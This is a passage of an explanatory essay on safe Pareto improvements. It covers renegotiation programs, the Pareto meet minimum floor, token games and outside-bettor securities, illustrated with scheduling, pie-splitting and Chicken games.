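    IF both programs replace that outcome with the same improvement THEN
        play this program's part of the improvement
    ELSE
        play this program's part of the outcome
```

Each program contains a function that maps every outcome to one at least as good for both players. In the Scheduling Game, two people's assistants must name the same meeting slot. Suppose the defaults are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2". If both functions replace mismatched slots with slot 3, the players meet at slot 3 and get 1 each instead of 0.

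Two owners who both do this can't end up worse off than with their defaults. But each owner chooses alone, without knowing whether the other's program will renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that adding the procedure never lowers an owner's payoff, by going through what the other program might be:

- If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the new program does what the default would have done. The other program responds as it would have to the default, so the payoff is the same.
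- If the other program renegotiates but proposes a different improvement, both programs play their defaults, so the payoff is again the same.
- If both propose the same improvement, the owner gets at least as much as before.

So whatever an owner believes about the other's program, it expects to do at least as well by adding the procedure. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an owner who expects the same payoff either way prefers to renegotiate. Every owner then has a reason to use some renegotiation program.

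The first case assumes what the paper calls certainty that renegotiation won't be punished, meaning that a program which doesn't renegotiate treats a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat that program's default. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an owner has no apparent reason to respond differently to a program that doesn't behave differently towards it.

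The best-known programs in this field violate that assumption. Suppose owner 1 expects owner 2 to submit the matching program that gives owner 1 0.7 and owner 2 0.3. Owner 1 can get that share by submitting an exact copy. If owner 1 puts the copy inside a renegotiation program, the texts differ, owner 2's program demands the whole pie, and both get nothing. The same problem arises with the conditional program that concedes only to the exact text "demand 0.8". Its owner could write it to ignore any added renegotiation procedure when comparing texts, but if the other owner doesn't expect this, they have good reason not to add one.

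The programs must also recognise each other as renegotiation programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a program can check whether another's code follows a shared template, and leave looser kinds of recognition to future work.

### Agreeing on the improvement

Renegotiation changes nothing if the programs propose different improvements. Player 1 could write a program that replaces a mismatch with slot 1, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3, and player 2 could write one that replaces it with slot 2. Because the proposals differ, the defaults go ahead and both players get 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. It would arise in their desert example if the countries could also agree that Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully whenever both leaders claim it. Aliceland would prefer that improvement, and Bobbesia would prefer the original one.

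An owner may still gain by accepting whatever improvement the other side demands, as long as it cannot be safely improved further. In bargaining problems this removes the conflict, which helps both sides, but the compliant owner lets the other side choose how to divide the gain.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a solution that doesn't require one side to comply. Each program lists a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one:

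```
IF the other program does not follow this template THEN
    do what the default does against it
ELSE
    outcome = what the two defaults would do against each other
    overlap = the outcomes that both programs accept in its place
    IF the overlap is not empty THEN
        outcome = the selection rule's choice from the overlap
    play this program's part of the outcome
```

The selection rule is the same in both programs. It always picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap.

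Suppose that player 1 accepts every outcome that gives player 2 at most 1, including its own favourite, (3, 1). If player 2 likewise accepts every outcome that gives player 1 at most 1, the outcomes they both accept give each player at most 1. The best of these is (1, 1), so they meet at slot 3. If player 2 also accepts (3, 1), the rule picks that instead, because it is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2. Player 1 therefore loses nothing here by accepting (1, 1).

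DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the owners don't need to bargain separately over the selection rule, because any outcome that two programs reach under one rule is also available under any other if each program narrows its set to that outcome. An owner therefore has no reason to hold out for a particular rule, although both must still use the same one, just as they must use the same programming language to compare texts.

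### Why the sets depend on the other program

Using a fixed set of acceptable outcomes can still hurt a player. Suppose player 1 accepts only outcomes that give it at least 2, and is unsure which of two programs player 2 has submitted. One of them accepts only outcomes that give player 1 at most 1. Against that program, no outcome is acceptable to both players, so both get 0. Player 1 would do better against it by also accepting (1, 1).

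The other possible program accepts (1, 1) and (2, 0.8), which the players can reach through a lottery over slot 1, slot 3 and not meeting. The two programs would agree on (2, 0.8) if player 1's program did not add (1, 1) to the outcomes it accepts. With (1, 1) added, both programs accept both outcomes. Neither outcome is better for both players, so the selection rule may pick (1, 1), which gives player 1 one point less. Player 1 should therefore accept (1, 1) from the first program but not from the second, which its program can do by reading the other's code.

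DiGiovanni and colleagues give a general recipe for what to add. It uses the Pareto meet minimum, the pair made up of each player's lowest payoff among all efficient outcomes. Write this floor as (f₁, f₂), and let (a₁, a₂) be the outcome that the programs would reach without any addition. Player 1 adds every outcome (u₁, u₂) for which

u₂ = max(f₂, a₂) and u₁ ≥ max(f₁, a₁).

These outcomes give player 2 exactly the higher of its floor and its previous payoff. Player 1 gets at least the higher of its own floor and its previous payoff. Player 2 does the same with the roles reversed.

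In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes run from (1, 3) to (3, 1) if the players can use lotteries, so the floor is (1, 1). After a mismatch, player 1 adds the outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and itself between 1 and 3. Player 2 adds those that give player 1 exactly 1 and itself between 1 and 3. The only outcome both add is (1, 1). If the programs would otherwise have agreed on (2, 0.8), player 1 adds only outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and itself at least 2, so the addition can't leave it worse off.

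Player 1 stops there because accepting more outcomes could backfire. If it also accepted (1.5, 2.5), a player 2 that would have accepted (3, 1) could withdraw that option and get 2.5 instead of 1. The outcomes in the recipe give player 2 no such reason, since it gets exactly 1 from each.

Theorem 3 of the paper applies to any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than the floor. In a subjective equilibrium, each program is best given its owner's beliefs, which may be mistaken. If both owners extend their programs using the recipe, the new programs are still best given the same beliefs, and each player gets at least its floor. Against any given opponent, the additions leave both players at least as well off as before. When both programs include the additions, their sets always overlap.

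The theorem assumes that the players can choose from a continuous range of outcomes. They must be certain that a program without the template would treat a program that uses it the same way as that program's default, and that if the other program responds to the additions at all, it will be only by accepting some of them too. The selection rule must also be consistent, meaning that adding outcomes that are all at least as good for both players as its old choice can't make either player worse off.

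The floor comes from Matthew Rabin's *A Model of Pre-game Communication*, where players are guaranteed it only if they know each other's strategies. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that the programs' owners are more like players who have to guess each other's strategies. Their theorem still guarantees the floor because the programs can respond to each other's acceptable sets and the owners' beliefs rule out punishment.

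### What the floor is worth

Renegotiation guarantees a party its payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least, which is usually the one where it gives in completely. The guarantee is worth the difference between that payoff and the party's payoff from a breakdown.

| Dispute | Efficient outcomes | Breakdown | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | (1, 3) to (3, 1) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Four-corner problem | (4, 6) to (12, 0) | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |
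| Plain pie | (0, 1) to (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the Scheduling Game, both players gain from meeting even at the other's favourite time, so both gain from the floor. Their payoffs at the floor total 2 out of a possible 4. Two firms choosing a common technical standard are in a similar position if each would rather adopt its rival's standard than sell incompatible products.

In the four-corner problem, owner 2 has no use for more than two thirds of the pie, so every efficient division gives owner 1 at least a third, worth 4 to owner 1. At the floor, owner 1 gets that undisputed third and the rest is wasted. Two farmers sharing a river are in this position if one has too little land to use all the water.

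The guarantee in the four-corner problem is fragile because owner 2 gets 0 with or without it. The theorem covers this case only because DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that an indifferent owner will accept more outcomes. If owner 2 had even a slight wish to hurt owner 1, it would refuse (4, 0), and owner 1 would lose its 4.

On the plain pie, each owner's worst efficient outcome is to get nothing, the same as in a breakdown. The theorem therefore guarantees each owner at least 0, which every pair of programs already achieves. It also adds nothing for heirs dividing a sum of money if getting none of it is as bad for them as never settling.

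The guarantee returns if each owner can use only a limited share of the pie. If neither can use more than a share c, with c between 1/2 and 1, every efficient division gives each at least 1 − c, so each is guaranteed that much. A cap of 0.6 guarantees each owner 0.4, or 80% of the pie between them, while a cap of 0.9 guarantees each only 0.1.

The guarantee also matters when breakdown is worse than surrender, as in the extreme case of a war that both sides would rather lose than fight. Suppose a clash over the plain pie leads to a lawsuit that costs each owner 0.5. The floor is still (0, 0), but breakdown now gives (−0.5, −0.5), so renegotiation saves each owner 0.5 even though neither gets any pie.

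The result depends on which outcomes are included. In the desert game, a country that keeps its army can invade one that doesn't, with payoffs of 5 and −5. That outcome is efficient because no other outcome gives the invader as much. Applied literally to the full game, the definition puts the floor at (−5, −5), which is worse than war at (−3, −3), so the theorem guarantees nothing. Each country can guarantee itself at least 0 by keeping its army and refraining whenever the other demands the desert. Leaving out the outcomes in which a country gets less than 0 would raise the floor to (0, 0), but the paper's definition includes them.

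### Would an owner refuse?

An owner might refuse to let their program renegotiate because they worry that opponents will demand more. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for refusing. Opponents who also renegotiate might demand more because a breakdown would harm them less, and opponents who don't might demand more from anyone who does.

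The Scheduling Game shows how this could happen. Without renegotiation, player 1 should insist on slot 1 only if it thinks that player 2 will give way with a probability q above one third. If the programs replace a clash with (1, 1), insisting earns

3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 2q,

which is more than the 1 it gets by giving in, for any q above 0. Player 1 no longer has any reason to give in. If player 2 would have insisted anyway, the players now get (1, 1) instead of (1, 3), so the guarantee has cost player 2 two points. Theorem 3 doesn't rule this out, because it compares each program with its own extended version and doesn't ask whether the owner would have chosen a different default.

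A more generous fallback makes the problem worse. On the plain pie, demanding 0.8 instead of half was worthwhile only if the other owner would give way with probability above 0.625. If a clash gave each owner 0.4, that threshold would drop to 0.25. The floor, at least, never makes a clash better for an owner than giving in.

DiGiovanni answers that an owner should take part only if the other side's demands don't depend on whether it does. The agenda describes two versions of this condition. Participation independence requires an owner to make the same demands as it would if the other side had not taken part, which holds automatically when the owners submit their programs independently. Foreknowledge independence requires the same demands as if the owner had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. If an owner demands 60% of the pie whether or not the other side takes part,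 but would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side wouldn't, it meets the first condition but fails the second. The same is true of Player 1 when it insists on slot 1 because it counts on the fallback. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether the second condition is necessary.

Simulated conflict follows the same principle. Two countries might agree to bargain as before but, if bargaining fails, to hold a lottery for the territory instead of a war, with each country's chance of winning the lottery equal to its chance of winning the war. Suppose the territory is worth 1, the chances are 70% and 30%, and each side loses 0.3 by fighting. War then yields 0.4 and 0 on average, while the lottery yields 0.7 and 0.3. Neither side has to accept the other's idea of a fair split, but each must bargain as if war still threatened. This doesn't help owners who are simply dividing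 a pie, because neither side wins when their bargaining breaks down, so a lottery has no contest to simulate.

### Punishing a larger set

The other doubtful assumption is that nobody responds to the additions by accepting fewer outcomes. Suppose player 2's program would have accepted any outcome that gives player 1 at most 2, because a breakdown would leave player 2 with nothing. Player 1's extended program now offers (1, 1) to any program that follows the template. Player 2 can therefore lower its limit to 1 against such programs, because it will get at least 1 even if player 1 insists on its favourite outcome.

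DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with this objection and accepts that the second algorithm "should be reworked", because it makes its fallback offer unconditionally. The proposed fix is to make the offer only to programs that don't bargain harder against programs that make it. Player 2 would then lose the fallback if it lowered its limit. DiGiovanni thinks the fix looks straightforward but has not confirmed that it works formally. Theorem 3 follows from its assumptions, but sensible owners may not hold the beliefs it requires.

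Reading the other program closely may also be unwise. An owner may fear that others will exploit how its program responds to details. It might then have the program check only whether the other program renegotiates at all, and demand more if it does. The argument against punishment assumes that owners respond to finer distinctions. Each program must also be able to verify how the other would have behaved against programs it isn't facing. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid this requirement, since the other side could just check that an agent's goal has changed. The theorem also assumes that the owners submit their programs independently. Unpublished work suggests that its main argument holds without this assumption, but DiGiovanni says that this needs more careful checking.

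Owners can also accidentally make commitments that rule out renegotiation. In the agenda's example, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, which prevents it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available to ask. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test whether current models endorse such commitments or reason badly about the alternatives. The agenda reports, from informal experience, that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

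### Above the floor

Owners who repeat the procedure, with each round's result becoming the default for the next, may still do no better than the floor. DiGiovanni and colleagues show in an appendix that this can happen even if every round improves on the last.

In the Scheduling Game, suppose that the programs renegotiate for ten rounds, and that each player expects the other to concede a little more every round until it accepts nearly everything the player wants in the last. Each player's best reply is to concede as little as possible, say 0.001 per round. Player 1 then expects to finish at (2.99, 1.01). If both players reason this way, both payoffs rise only from 1 to 1.01. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, in bargaining problems with a continuous range of outcomes, beliefs that keep both players this close to the floor exist for any number of rounds and any margin, however small.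 They don't claim that players usually end up there.

Recent work looks for improvements that don't require the owners to negotiate over a set of outcomes. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify after the fact, and *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies how to infer that one game is safely better than another. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) builds on token games, in which players choose between meaningless labels after committing to act in the real game according to the labels chosen. If the token game has the same structure as the original and its payoffs are at least as high in every case, the players should play it the same way and do at least as well as they would have in the original.

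One example is a game of Chicken in which both players get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which gives 8 to player 1 and 0 to player 2. Player 2 would never choose this on its own, since swerving is always better for it. But conceding is useful if the players can transfer payoffs, because the two payoffs total 8. When player 1's label is "dare" and player 2's is "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 transfers 3 to it, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Similar commitments turn every payoff v from daring or swerving into 0.5v + 2.5, which is never lower than v here. If both labels are "dare", each player now gets −2 instead of −9.

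This method can't help with the plain pie, even with transfers. To keep the structure of the game, the players must change each owner's payoffs by a straight-line formula, as in the example. Exact splits already use the whole pie, so neither owner can gain without the other losing, and the payoffs from those splits must stay the same. A straight-line formula that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves them all unchanged, so a clash still gives both owners 0.

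Money from outside the game avoids this obstacle. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's owners would proceed as follows:

1. They sell an outside bettor a security that will pay whatever part of the pie their demands would have wasted, and they split the price equally.
2. They choose labels in place of demands.
3. They divide the whole pie whatever the labels are. Each owner keeps what its label would have earned as a real demand, and the bettor gets the rest.

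If the labels clash, the bettor gets the whole pie and the owners get none of it. Suppose a clash has a probability of 36%, as in the mixed equilibrium where each owner submits "demand 0.8" 60% of the time. The security is then worth 0.36. If the bettor pays that much, each owner receives 0.18 for certain, even on a plain pie, where the floor is 0. Each owner's average payoff rises from 0.32 to 0.5.

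The scheme needs a payoff the owners can hand over, such as money, and a bettor who can't influence the game, since the bettor profits from a clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also require that the owners make no other commitments before the sale, because the owners could otherwise raise the price by committing to clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest keeping the proceeds in escrow until after play, so the price doesn't change what the owners believe about each other.

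They also tested the other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Token games with transfers produced safe improvements more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. Transfers also made it harder to agree on which improvement to take, because they let the players shift gains from one to the other. Random payoffs are only a rough guide to real disputes, but the same difficulty arises when two owners sell a security on their pie. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have them split the price of 0.36 equally, but an owner who holds out for more than half reopens the original dispute over a smaller sum.
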